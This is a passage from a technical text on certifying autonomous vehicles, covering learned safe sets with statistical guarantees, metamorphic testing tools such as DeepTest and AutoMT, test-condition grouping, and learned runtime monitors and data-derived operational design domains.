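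The assumption that a finite Lipschitz constant L exists is hard to justify for driving. If software starts braking at 6 m/s² when time to collision falls below 2 s, two states on either side of that threshold lead to speeds that differ by 0.6 m/s after a tenth of a second, however close the states were, so no finite L exists. The method also assumes that each state has exactly one successor, but a lead driver in a given state may or may not brake. Recordings can't establish L because the steepest change they contain is only a lower bound on it.

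### Limiting how closely the set can follow the data

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, use the same sample to build and certify a set, but restrict its shape. The set consists of the allowed states x where a function h(x) is zero or positive, and h has m adjustable parameters. If f(x) is the state that follows x, the program requires

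h(f(x)) ≥ γ h(x)

for every sampled x, with a constant γ between 0 and 1. Whenever x is in the set, this condition puts f(x) in the set too. Among the functions that satisfy it, the program looks for one that gives a large set. The required sample size is

N ≥ (2/α) × (ln(1/β) + m + 1).

With confidence 1 − β, at most a share α of all allowed states then violates the condition. (This α is a probability and is unrelated to the α in "α-shape".) If the set contains a share V of the allowed states, at least a share 1 − α/V of its states have a successor inside it. Wu and colleagues call such a set probably approximately correct, where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted exceptions.

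The term m raises the number of samples needed because the same data are used both to learn the set and to check it. In an example with two variables, α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻²⁰, the function had 91 parameters and the program needed 27,611 samples, compared with 4,583 for checking a set fixed in advance. The learned set contained 53.5% of the allowed states, so at least 98.1% of its states had a successor inside it.

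Wu and colleagues also simulated a million starting states for 500 steps and found that 59.1% of the allowed states stay inside the allowed region. The learned set lay entirely within this group. With α = 0.3 and only 921 samples, the program returned a set with 66.5% of the allowed states. This is more than the 59.1% that stay inside, so the set must include states that eventually leave, which the looser guarantee allows.

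Wu and colleagues say that the sample size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is true for a fixed m. But a function flexible enough for a complicated state needs more parameters. A quadratic polynomial in 12 variables has 91 parameters, the same number as in the two-variable example. A fourth-degree polynomial in the 13 variables of multi-vehicle traffic has 2,380, which raises N to about 485,000.

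The guarantee also weakens when the set fills little of the space. The shape for trucks on German motorways filled 4.4% of the 13-dimensional space. With α = 0.01, a set of that size would guarantee only that at least 77% of its states have a successor inside the set.

The samples are drawn uniformly from the allowed states. Wu and colleagues describe this distribution as a reference measure, not the distribution of real traffic. They add that the one-step guarantee applies again whenever the system is in the set. But after one step the states are no longer uniformly distributed, so the example in which every drive reaches a single exit state applies here too. For systems with a control input, the method shows only that some input keeps the next state in the set. A developer assessing finished software needs the version without a free input.

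### Learned assumptions about other drivers

Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, makes the assumptions about other road users explicit by treating an encounter between two cars as a game. The subject vehicle tries to keep as far from a collision as it can, while the other car tries to cause one. For each combined state, the calculation gives the smallest margin the subject vehicle can still guarantee within a set time, and the actions that keep that margin from shrinking.

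If the other car may do anything physically possible, very few states count as safe. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) therefore use collision-free driving data to learn what other drivers do when their safety is at risk. They assume that sensible drivers never enter a state where they can no longer avoid a collision. They limit how fast a driver may approach danger with a formula whose parameters they adjust to fit the recorded actions as tightly as possible. When computing which states are safe, they then allow the other car only actions within these limits. In motorway driving data, they found this method less conservative than other common ways of judging safety.

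An invented example shows how much the learned limits matter. One car follows another, both at 30 m/s, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader can brake at 9 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 55 m to avoid a collision. If the learned limit on the leader's braking is 5 m/s², the calculated gap is 15 m. This gap, 40 m shorter, is safe only if leaders never brake harder than 5 m/s².

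The limit on the leader's braking also comes from data, so it has the same statistical problems. If 5 m/s² is the hardest braking in 999 exchangeable events, the chance that the next leader brakes harder is at most 1 in 1,000. Using only collision-free demonstrations adds to the problem, because they may leave out the hardest braking. An engineer can at least inspect a braking limit and compare it with crash records, which is harder to do with a learned set in 13 dimensions. The calculation covers only two cars, so it doesn't account for a third car that forces the leader to brake.

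### Methods, assumptions and guarantees

| Method | Assumption | Statement obtained | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count transitions that stay inside | Set fixed in advance; independent transitions from the relevant traffic | With confidence 1 − β, the average chance of leaving at the next step is at most ε | Successive frames, reused data, mined clips, new software or traffic |
| Count whole runs or drives | Set fixed in advance; independent runs from the relevant traffic | The same bound, for a whole run | Runs that share conditions, or a claim about longer drives |
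| Count failure-free miles | Independent miles from the relevant traffic | With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate per mile is below a limit | Easier miles than in service, new software |
| Take the largest of N values | Old and new values are exchangeable | A new value is larger with a chance of at most 1/(N + 1), averaged over data collections | Many values from one drive, or a change in traffic |
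| Learn and certify on separate data (Hashimoto and colleagues) | Known features that determine the chance of each next state | With a stated confidence, some choice of actions keeps every state of the set inside for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε | Wrong features, or software that chooses other actions |
| Restrict the set to m parameters (Wu and colleagues) | Independent, uniformly drawn states; each state and input has one successor | With confidence 1 − β, at least 1 − α/V of the states in the set stay inside for one step | Traffic that favours the exceptions, a very small set, random behaviour |
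| Limit how fast successors diverge (Strong and colleagues) | Known L; each state has one successor; no noise | The system never leaves the set | Sudden switches in the software, unpredictable drivers, an L that is too small |
| Learn limits for other drivers (Leung and colleagues) | The other car stays within the learned limits; the model of both cars is correct | From a safe state, the vehicle has a response that avoids a collision within the set time | Harder braking or steering than in the demonstrations, a third vehicle |

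## Testing whether driving behaviour stays the same when conditions change

A vehicle can stay inside its safe set and still keep a different distance behind a red truck than behind a white one. A tester can find such effects by changing one condition that should not matter in a driving situation and comparing the vehicle's actions before and after. The tester does not need to know the ideal steering angle or speed, because the vehicle's behaviour in the original situation is the reference. This suits driving, where several responses are often acceptable. However, the comparison misses any error the vehicle makes in both situations.

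### Writing down what should change and what should not

Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write it as

ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Here x₁ is the original input, x₂ the changed input and f the system under test. The input relation (ir) defines which change the tester may make, and the output relation (or) defines how the two outputs must compare. The example is a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1 and for 1 + 2π, although a program that always returned zero would also pass.

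In driving, the output relation usually takes one of two forms. If g changes a situation s, the requirement that an action a (such as the steering angle) stays the same within a tolerance φ is

|a(g(s)) − a(s)| ≤ φ.

If the change should make the vehicle slow down by at least δ, the requirement on its speed v is

v(g(s)) ≤ v(s) − δ.

A relation also needs a condition for when it applies:

| Change | Expected result | Applies when |
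|---|---|---|
| A parked car is red instead of white | Same steering and speed | Always |
| Night replaces day | Lower speed | The vehicle was driving too fast for the range of its headlights |
| A 50 km/h sign appears | Lower speed | The vehicle was driving faster than 50 km/h |
| A green light appears at a junction | Same speed | The vehicle was already moving |

The last two relations come from *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which experts reviewed relations that language models had written. The experts objected that a car at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down for a 50 km/h sign, and that a stationary car should not remain stopped when the light turns green. Without the conditions in the right-hand column, a test would report correct driving as a fault.

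The work then goes as follows:

1. Choose a condition and write down why it should not matter, or what effect it should have.
2. Select situations in which the relation applies.
3. Run each original situation several times to see how much the vehicle's behaviour varies by itself.
4. Change only the chosen condition, run the situation again and compare.
5. Look at each violation to find out whether the vehicle, the relation or the changed input is at fault.

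### DeepTest and DeepRoad

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, an early tool of this kind, to test neural networks that turn camera images into steering angles. They tried it on three highly ranked entries from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. DeepTest changes the brightness or contrast of an image, blurs, shifts or rotates it, or adds fog or rain, and the steering angle should stay roughly the same.

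Requiring exactly the same angle would flag many harmless differences, so the researchers required

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle, θₜ the network's angle for the changed image, and MSE the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value allows larger errors.

This formula compares the network's steering with the human driver's, not with the network's own output for the original image, so DeepTest measures accuracy in changed conditions more than invariance. Suppose the limit is 14 degrees and the human drives straight on. A network that steers 10 degrees left on the original image and 10 degrees right on the foggy one passes, although its steering changed by 20 degrees. If the fog instead moves the steering from 12 to 15 degrees left, the network fails after a change of only 3 degrees.

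With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 330 for single simple changes and 820 for combinations of changes. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the fog errors. Tian and colleagues inspected the reports and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms.

That low figure depends on a wide tolerance. For the network Chauffeur, the published mean squared error is 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so λ = 5 allows an error of √(5 × 0.06) × 25, or about 14 degrees. The paper defines the steering angle as the angle of the front wheels, so the test would not report an unwanted 13-degree turn of the wheels, which is enough for a sharp corner.

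Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's fog and rain looked artificial. They trained an image generator on 1,000 frames from an online video of heavy snow and 1,000 from one of hard rain, then used it to add this weather to Udacity's recordings. They compared each network's output for the changed image directly with its output for the original. The table shows how many images changed the steering by more than a given angle:

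| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's figures for rain are suspicious. Its count is the same at 10 and 40 degrees, so every image that changed the steering by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is less stable because it keeps no memory of earlier images. The test may also contribute, because Autumn calculates motion between frames while the generator changes each frame separately. If the generated rain flickers between frames, Autumn could register the flicker as motion, and the result would reveal little about how it handles real rain.

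Rwightman was the most consistent network, yet Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the competition. A network can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always steered straight ahead would have no violations. A tester should therefore first check that the vehicle drives well in the original situations.

In both studies, the networks processed recorded images without controlling a car, so the size of a steering error does not reliably show how dangerous it is. At 20 m/s, an uncorrected error of half a degree at the front wheels moves a car about 2.5 metres sideways in two seconds, while an error of 20 degrees in a single frame may hardly move it. Running both situations in a simulator, with the software in control, shows whether the vehicle corrects the error or leaves its lane.

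### Choosing the tolerance

A tight tolerance turns ordinary variation into false alarms, and a loose one misses real effects. Suppose a vehicle steers around a parked car, and its largest steering angle varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 degrees. Suppose also that a fault adds 2 degrees whenever the parked car is red. If the variation follows a normal distribution, comparing one run of each situation gives these error rates:

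| Tolerance | False alarms without the fault | Misses with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 16% | 8% |
| 2° | 0.5% | 50% |
| 3° | under 0.01% | 92% |

More runs reduce both kinds of error. If the tester runs each situation four times and compares the averages, a tolerance of 1 degree gives 0.5% false alarms and 0.2% misses.

The tolerance should also be small enough that any difference it allows is harmless, for example because the vehicle stays well inside its lane. If runs under identical conditions differ by more than a harmless amount, the vehicle's behaviour is already too variable.

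It helps to report results for several tolerances. For single simple changes, DeepTest's error count fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, so the result depends almost entirely on the chosen tolerance. In fog, the count fell only from 9,018 to 4,448 and then 2,801 at the same tolerances, so many of the fog errors must have been very large.

### Comparing two versions of the software

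Yousefizadeh and colleagues applied metamorphic relations to software updates. In the CARLA simulator, they compared the original version of Interfuser, a driving system that combines camera and laser data, with a version they had retrained on additional data. They used 11 relations from earlier studies. Five require the vehicle to slow down, for example at night, in rain or when a pedestrian appears ahead. The other six require the steering to stay the same while the vehicle avoids an obstacle, even if the obstacle's speed or size changes.

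Their program, CoCoMagic, searches for situations in which the two versions violate a relation to different degrees. It maintains a collection of traffic situations and a collection of changes, and pairs situations with changes. It keeps the most revealing members of each collection and some others for variety, then recombines and alters them to create new ones. Each test takes about two minutes, and the researchers limited each search to 500 simulations. CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences between the versions than random search or a standard genetic algorithm.

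When a test shows a substantial violation, the program runs it two more times and uses the median of the three results to reduce the effect of random variation in the simulator. It then fits simple rules to the results, such as "the versions differ more in fog at speeds above 70 km/h", so that engineers know where to look.

The score does not show which version is worse, and it is zero when a fault is equally severe in both. A developer therefore also has to test the new version on its own before approving it.

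To measure a violation of an "unchanged speed" relation, the researchers suggest subtracting the tolerance from the speed difference at each moment and averaging the results. Averaging can hide a short but serious difference. Suppose the tolerance is 2 m/s and the two runs match for nine seconds, then differ by 10 m/s for one second. The average is (9 × (−2) + 8) / 10 = −1 m/s, which counts as no violation. Checking the largest difference as well would catch the violation.

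Some of the relations are also doubtful. One requires the same steering around an obstacle when the subject vehicle becomes larger, but a wider vehicle may need to steer further out. Engineers should review such relations before treating violations as faults.

The search favours situations close to a set of about 800 that the researchers had collected from earlier simulated drives. However, only one situation in each pair has to be close to this set, so a realistic original can be paired with an unrealistic changed version without penalty.

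### Relations taken from traffic rules

People wrote all the relations described so far, except those the experts reviewed. Liang and colleagues automated this step with AutoMT, which derives relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three language models each turn a rule into a relation that specifies a place, a change and an expected response, and a consistency check selects the best version. A vision-language model then describes a recorded clip, and AutoMT chooses a relation that fits it. Image-editing software makes the change in one image, and a video generator turns the result into a short clip.

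Three experts approved over 93% of the relations for each region. Producing the changed clips was harder, and only about half of them passed an automatic check that the intended change was visible. After further checks on the road type and the logic of the relation, 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian ones remained valid.

AutoMT tested six small networks that predict speed and steering. Each network violated a relation in 9 to 28% of the German tests and 12 to 22% of the Californian ones. With nine relations written by people, the rates were 5 to 16% on the German tests and 9 to 16% on the Californian ones. AutoMT's rates may be higher because it made 46 different kinds of change instead of nine, but false alarms would raise them too.

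To check for false alarms, the researchers showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's response was reasonable:

| | Drivers found it unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The paper calls 14.8% the false positive rate, but that is the share of all pairs that were false alarms. The drivers judged 34% of the violations AutoMT reported to be false alarms, and AutoMT missed 39% of the responses they found unreasonable. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so their judgement is an uncertain standard. They didn't judge the pairs from the nine hand-written relations, so this check can't show which set of relations works better.

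In one miss, AutoMT added a red light and the network reduced its speed. This satisfied the "slow down" relation, but the relation was too weak because the drivers expected the network to stop. In one false alarm, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe.

AutoMT also sets its tolerance from how much the six networks disagree. A network's result can therefore change when the tester adds or removes another network, even if its own driving stays the same. Repeated runs of the network under test would be a better basis for the tolerance.

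An image editor can change more than the tester intended. When AutoMT added pedestrians to one scene, it also removed some trees, so a change in the network's response might have come from either edit. If a vehicle has several sensors, editing only the camera image can also make their data inconsistent. For example, the camera image may show heavy rain while the laser scan still shows a dry day, a combination that real weather doesn't produce.

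Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their generated snow and rain only by eye. A stronger check would use held-out recordings of real rain to test whether a network that makes large errors in generated rain also makes them on similar roads in real rain. If it doesn't, the violations may only show that the network is sensitive to the image generator.

Training on generated images needs the same check. Tian and colleagues retrained the Epoch network on images with artificial fog and rain, which reduced its mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. But the test images came from the same recording as the new training images and had the same kind of artificial fog.

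### Grouping conditions and splitting the groups

Testers can't try every change in every part of the operational design domain (ODD), so they group similar conditions and assume that one test represents its group. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call this assumption believed equivalence. Two tests belong to the same group if they match in every category, such as time of day. Believed equivalence holds if, for any two tests x and y in the same group,

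e(x, f(x)) = e(y, f(y)),

where the function e evaluates the result, for example as right or wrong. The equivalence is only "believed" because it covers the tests run so far, and the next one may contradict it.

Cheng and Yan describe a program that detects a vehicle ahead. Two categories, day or night and vehicle or no vehicle, give four groups. Suppose the program is right in every test, and then misses a white truck in heavy snow by day. If the program should have detected the truck, engineers correct the software and keep the groups. If they accept that it can't detect the truck in such conditions, the group for daytime with a vehicle was too broad and they have to divide it.

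They can add a category for snow, or split "vehicle" into white vehicles and others. If the program had already detected white cars by day without snow, splitting by colour alone would leave the missed truck in the same group as those cars, and the group would still contain both right and wrong results. Adding the snow category would separate the truck from the cars.

This still doesn't establish that snow caused the failure. To find out, the tester can change one condition at a time, testing the same white truck on a clear day and a dark truck in the same snow. If the program detects both, only the combination of white and snow is a problem, and the groups need to be divided by both colour and snow. There are then 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 groups. If the earlier tests included no snow and no white vehicles at night, they cover five of these, and the test with the missed truck covers a sixth. Coverage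 has fallen from 100% to 50% because the tester now knows that more groups need to be tested.

For a numerical condition such as speed, the tester has to choose a threshold that divides the tests into groups. If tests at 12, 18 and 24 m/s pass and one at 28 m/s fails, any threshold between 24 and 28 m/s separates the passes from the failure. Cheng and Yan suggest keeping the threshold well away from the tested values and checking small variations around the new case. A threshold of 26 m/s is 2 m/s from the nearest test on each side, but only further tests can show where the behaviour changes.

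They tried automatic splitting on a lane-keeping network with six inputs, such as the car's sideways speed and its distance from the middle of the lane. They sorted the network's steering into five classes, from strong left to strong right. After 1,000 tests, the program had divided sideways speed into 28 intervals. After 80,000, it had 41, and new splits had become rare because, they explain, most new tests agreed with earlier ones.

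Another reason is that most groups were empty. Multiplying the final numbers of intervals for the six inputs gives about 11.7 million groups, so 80,000 tests can fill fewer than 1% of them. A group with one test or none can't contain a contradiction. The splits also depended on the order in which the program considered the inputs, so a split doesn't identify the condition that caused a difference. When the program started with the last input instead of the first, sideways speed still had a single interval after 1,000 tests, rather than 28.

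The number of groups, like the number of scenario classes, grows quickly as testers add categories. Cheng and Yan therefore propose covering every combination of values for each pair of categories. Fifty categories with two values each form 1,225 pairs with four combinations per pair, so this takes at most 4,900 tests instead of 2⁵⁰.

### Fitting the same rule in different parts of the ODD

Recorded drives can suggest which conditions to test. Signal temporal logic expresses rules about measured values over time, and a developer can leave a number in such a rule open and fit it to the logs. A rule for the minimum time gap is

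G (following → gap ≥ τ × speed).

G means "at every moment", and τ is the time gap in seconds. After another car cuts in, even a careful vehicle has a short gap for a while, so those moments need their own rule:

G (cut-in → F₀,₃ (gap ≥ τ × speed)).

F₀,₃ means "at some moment within the next three seconds". Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a related logic to check simulated drives for conditions that must always hold and conditions that must come true within a set number of steps. People specify those rules completely in advance, whereas in fitting they specify only the rule's form and take the value of τ from the logs.

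For one drive, the largest τ that satisfies the first rule is the smallest time gap in that drive, leaving out the seconds after cut-ins. The developer calculates this for every drive and compares the parts of the ODD. Invented results might look like this:

| Part of the ODD | Drives | Smallest time gap in any drive | Time gap that 95% of drives kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 1,000 | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |
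| Dry, night | 200 | 1.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Rain, day | 200 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s |

The last column suggests that the vehicle follows more closely in rain, where it should keep a longer gap, than on dry days. This comparison is fairer than one based on the smallest gap, which was recorded on a dry day, because there were five times as many dry drives and so more chances to record an extreme value. The rain value depends on about ten of 200 drives, so the developer should also report its 95% confidence interval, which runs roughly from the 4th to the 17th smallest gap.

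Denser traffic may explain the difference in behaviour between rainy and dry drives if most of the rainy ones took place in rush hour. The developer can compare rainy and dry drives at similar traffic densities, then run the same situations in simulation with and without rain. If the difference remains, later tests need a separate group for rain.

### How many pairs a claim needs

If none of 1,000 independent pairs violates a relation, the violation rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for runs without a failure. To bound the rate in 20 parts of the ODD at once, the developer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them, as for repeated attempts to certify a safe set. With 1,000 pairs in each part and no violations, each bound is then about 0.6%. To lower every bound to 0.3%, the developer needs about 2,000 pairs per part, or 40,000 in total.

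As with learned safe sets, the pairs have to be independent and a random sample of the situations the claim covers. Ten changed versions of one recording therefore don't count as ten pairs, and results from a search such as CoCoMagic's can't provide this bound.

Developers may also want to show that the average behaviour stays the same. A test that finds no statistically significant difference is not enough, since it may simply have used too few pairs. Suppose a developer decides that a change of up to 0.1 s in the average time gap is harmless, and that differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 s:

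| Pairs | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Within 0.1 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 s | −0.11 to 0.31 s | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.04 s | 0.01 to 0.07 s | Yes | Yes |

The ten pairs show no significant difference, but the true difference could be three times the permitted one. The 400 pairs show a real difference that is too small to matter. To claim that behaviour stays the same, the developer has to choose the permitted difference in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

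Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If rain lengthens the gap by 0.5 s in half of the situations and shortens it by 0.5 s in the rest, the average difference is zero, even though the difference in every pair exceeds the 0.1 s limit.

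## Learning the limits of the operating domain and watching for them on the road

A learned safe set of positions and speeds, or a test showing that rain doesn't change the driving, applies only in conditions like those the developer sampled. The vehicle so needs a runtime monitor that detects when these conditions no longer hold, early enough to slow down or stop. A rule such as "no fog" is a start, but nobody knows in advance how much fog a camera-based system can handle at each speed. Developers can learn such limits from examples of failure or from records of the conditions in which the vehicle has driven.

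### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

Torfah and colleagues proposed a framework for learning a monitor from failures in simulation. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates its definitions and tries out a variation. The framework treats the ODD as a set of observation sequences σ:

ODD = {σ : for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ, the next d steps satisfy φ}.

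Here τ is everything that has happened in the simulation so far, and obs(τ) is the part that the vehicle can observe. The safety specification is φ, such as "never touch the parked car", and d is the prediction horizon. The formula in the thesis covers every conceivable continuation, even one in which the vehicle accelerates into the parked car. Taken literally, the formula would leave the ODD almost empty, so the definition makes sense only for continuations that the vehicle can produce.

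The monitor examines the last few observations and raises an alarm if they fall outside the ODD. The developer trains it as follows:

1. Describe a scenario with random variations, simulate it many times and record what the vehicle could observe.
2. Label each short sequence of observations by whether the vehicle violates the specification within the next d steps.
3. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, on these sequences.
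4. Run new simulations and collect counterexamples, which are violations without an earlier alarm and alarms without a later violation.
5. Add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain, until the monitor makes few enough errors in fresh runs.

If an alarm makes the car brake, false alarms are hard to identify, because the braking may be why nothing happened. A simulator can check this by repeating the run with the same random choices but with the braking switched off. Cluitmans instead measured the share of runs with an alarm, the share with a violation and the rate of late alarms.

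Cluitmans tested decision trees in three scenarios of increasing complexity, each with a moving car and a parked one. In simple scenarios, the violation rate was very low and the alarm rate was stable. As complexity increased, the trees tended to overfit and raised far more alarms than there were violations. The original framework uses VerifAI, a toolkit that can search for failures. Cluitmans sampled scenarios without it, so the training data may have contained fewer rare failures.

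A finished monitor can have a statistical guarantee like that for a learned safe set. If a fixed monitor is wrong in a share e of N fresh, independent runs, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

If a monitor makes errors in 2% of 10,000 runs, the upper bound on its error rate is 3.2% at 95% confidence. But if only 100 of those runs contain a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%, so the developer needs a separate bound for missed alarms. Even if the monitor catches all 100 violations, it could miss up to 3% of future ones at the same confidence level. Both bounds apply only to traffic like that in the simulations, and the developer can't use the counterexamples from step 4 to calculate them.

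### Hidden conditions and observable stand-ins

A vehicle on the road doesn't have a simulator's exact values for the friction under each tyre and the position of every pedestrian. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) point out that monitoring a learned component is particularly difficult when the true answer is unavailable during operation. A monitor trained on the simulator's exact values would have no input on the road, so the developer has to replace each value with something the vehicle can measure.

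Under the definition of the ODD, if an icy road and a wet road produce the same observations and the vehicle slides on ice, those observations lie outside the ODD even when the road is only wet. A better measurable proxy for ice would let the vehicle continue on more wet roads.

Suppose a vehicle approaches a bend in 10,000 simulated runs. The bend is icy in 100 of them, and without a monitor the vehicle leaves its lane in exactly those runs. It can slow down enough if the alarm comes at least three seconds before the bend. Three invented monitors use different stand-ins for ice:

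| Alarm when | Missed | Too late | In time | False alarms | Runs with an alarm | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature is below 4 °C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 20% | 0% |
| It is below 4 °C and the road ahead looks shiny | 15 | 5 | 80 | 285 | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The wheels start to slip | 5 | 95 | 0 | 20 | 1.2% | 1% |

The wheel-slip monitor is the best of the three by the usual measures for classifiers. It detects 95% of the icy bends, and 83% of its alarms are correct. But its alarms come too late to prevent any violations, because the wheels slip only once the vehicle is on the ice. The temperature monitor prevents every violation but slows the vehicle in a fifth of all runs.

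Cluitmans argues that monitors should favour false alarms over missed ones, because a missed alarm can have far more serious consequences. This is reasonable if the vehicle responds to an alarm by slowing down before a bend, but less so if it responds with emergency braking in dense motorway traffic, which can cause a rear-end crash. The response also determines how much warning the vehicle needs. A vehicle travelling at 24 m/s takes 3 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² but 12 seconds at a gentle 2 m/s², and it is much harder to predict a failure 12 seconds ahead than 3.

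As with a scenario search, precision falls when the event is rarer. If ice is a tenth as common on real roads as in the simulation, but cold, shiny bends without ice are equally common in both, the second monitor raises about 36 false alarms for each timely alarm, instead of about four.

### Switching between controllers

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can sometimes switch controllers instead of stopping. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle with several neural-network controllers. A monitor chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk in the current conditions, and switches to a simpler, verified fail-safe controller if none is safe enough.

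Suppose network A violates the specification in 2% of dry runs and 20% of rainy ones, while network B violates it in 8% of dry runs and 6% of rainy ones. If a fifth of the runs are rainy, A alone fails in 5.6% of all runs and B alone in 7.6%. Using A on dry roads and B in rain reduces the failure rate to 2.8%. Averaging the two networks' steering commands could lose this advantage.

To learn the risks, the program repeatedly selects a set of conditions and a network, simulates a run and records whether the vehicle violated the specification. It then updates that network's logistic regression, which adds up the conditions using learned weights and converts the total into the probability of a violation. The researchers report significant improvements in safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios, compared with methods that ignore the conditions.

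The guarantee limits the regret, which is the largest difference in risk, over all conditions, between the chosen controller and the best choice. Regret can be low even when risk is high. If both networks fail in half of all foggy runs, choosing either has zero regret, so the vehicle's safety in fog depends on the switch to the fail-safe controller.

Logistic regression also limits which conditions the monitor can recognise. Suppose a network works at noon and at night but fails when the sun is low. A single weight for the sun's height can't represent this, because it lets the estimated risk only rise or only fall with height. The developer has to add a separate input for low sun, and would only know to do so if they already suspected the problem.

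### Building the ODD from recorded conditions

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD from records that the developer has labelled as inside it. Each record is a point xᵢ whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed and visibility. A kernel, a bell-shaped function centred on the record, gives every other point x an affinity between 0 and 1:

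αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the kernel's width in each direction. The method then combines the affinities to all records:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

A point x belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity to the records, α(x), is at least a threshold ζ. With a kernel width of 1, a point at distance 1 from one record and 2 from another has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14, which combine to 0.66. But ten identical records at distance 2 combine to 0.77, so a car waiting at a red light could enlarge the ODD by recording the same conditions repeatedly. The program therefore merges records closer together than the sensors can distinguish.

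The maximum kernel width is √(ln N) times the median distance between neighbouring records, where N is the number of records, so it shrinks as the data become denser. Isolated records get narrower kernels. To set ζ, the developer holds out some records from inside the ODD. With 99 held-out records and a permitted false-exclusion rate of 10%, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A new record from inside the ODD then has at most a 10% chance of falling below ζ, by the same exchangeability argument as for the smallest gap in 99 drives. This limits how often the monitor rejects familiar conditions, but not how often it accepts conditions outside the ODD.

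Christensen and colleagues prove that the total volume the method wrongly includes in or excludes from the hidden domain shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. The proof requires the records to be independent and spread uniformly over the domain, which must have at least two dimensions, a finite size and a reasonably regular boundary. Test fleets don't record uniformly, since they may drive hundreds of hours in sunshine for every hour in snow. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error for a given number of records.

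The researchers tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 records for each. They measured overlap as the area shared by the learned and true domains, divided by the area covered by either one. With ζ fixed at 0.5, the overlap was 86% for two separate discs and 78% for a banana shape. The convex hull, which also encloses the space between the discs, overlapped by only 49% and 34%, respectively.

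A Gaussian mixture model, a standard statistical method, ranked points better than the kernel method in all five test domains. The researchers don't claim that the kernel method estimates density better. Its advantage for certification is that the same records always produce the same ODD, regardless of the order in which the program reads them.

The threshold ζ matters a great deal in higher dimensions. In the five-dimensional test, ζ = 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. When the researchers instead set ζ from held-out records, they excluded at least 93.6% of outside points in each of the three domains they tried, including the five-dimensional one.

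The researchers also applied the method to the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs are known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and tested a million points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted lay inside the known ODD, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) if it had accepted every point. But with a permitted false-exclusion rate of 10%, it recognised only 59% of the test points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

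These results don't contradict the 10% limit, which applies to new records from the same source. Many of the test points lay in parts of the ODD that the recordings didn't cover. More data from the same source would hardly help. At the lowest threshold, using a random 5,000 of the vertical records was enough to recognise 63% of the test points in the known ODD, the same share as with all 622,110.

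The developer can also supply records that must stay outside the ODD. The program then narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity at each of these records is low enough. One test excluded states where two aircraft were at most 300 feet apart vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records wrongly accepted 55% of new points from this region, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. Supplying known records from the excluded region reduced the kernel method's rate to 0.55%.

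### Where data exist and where the vehicle works

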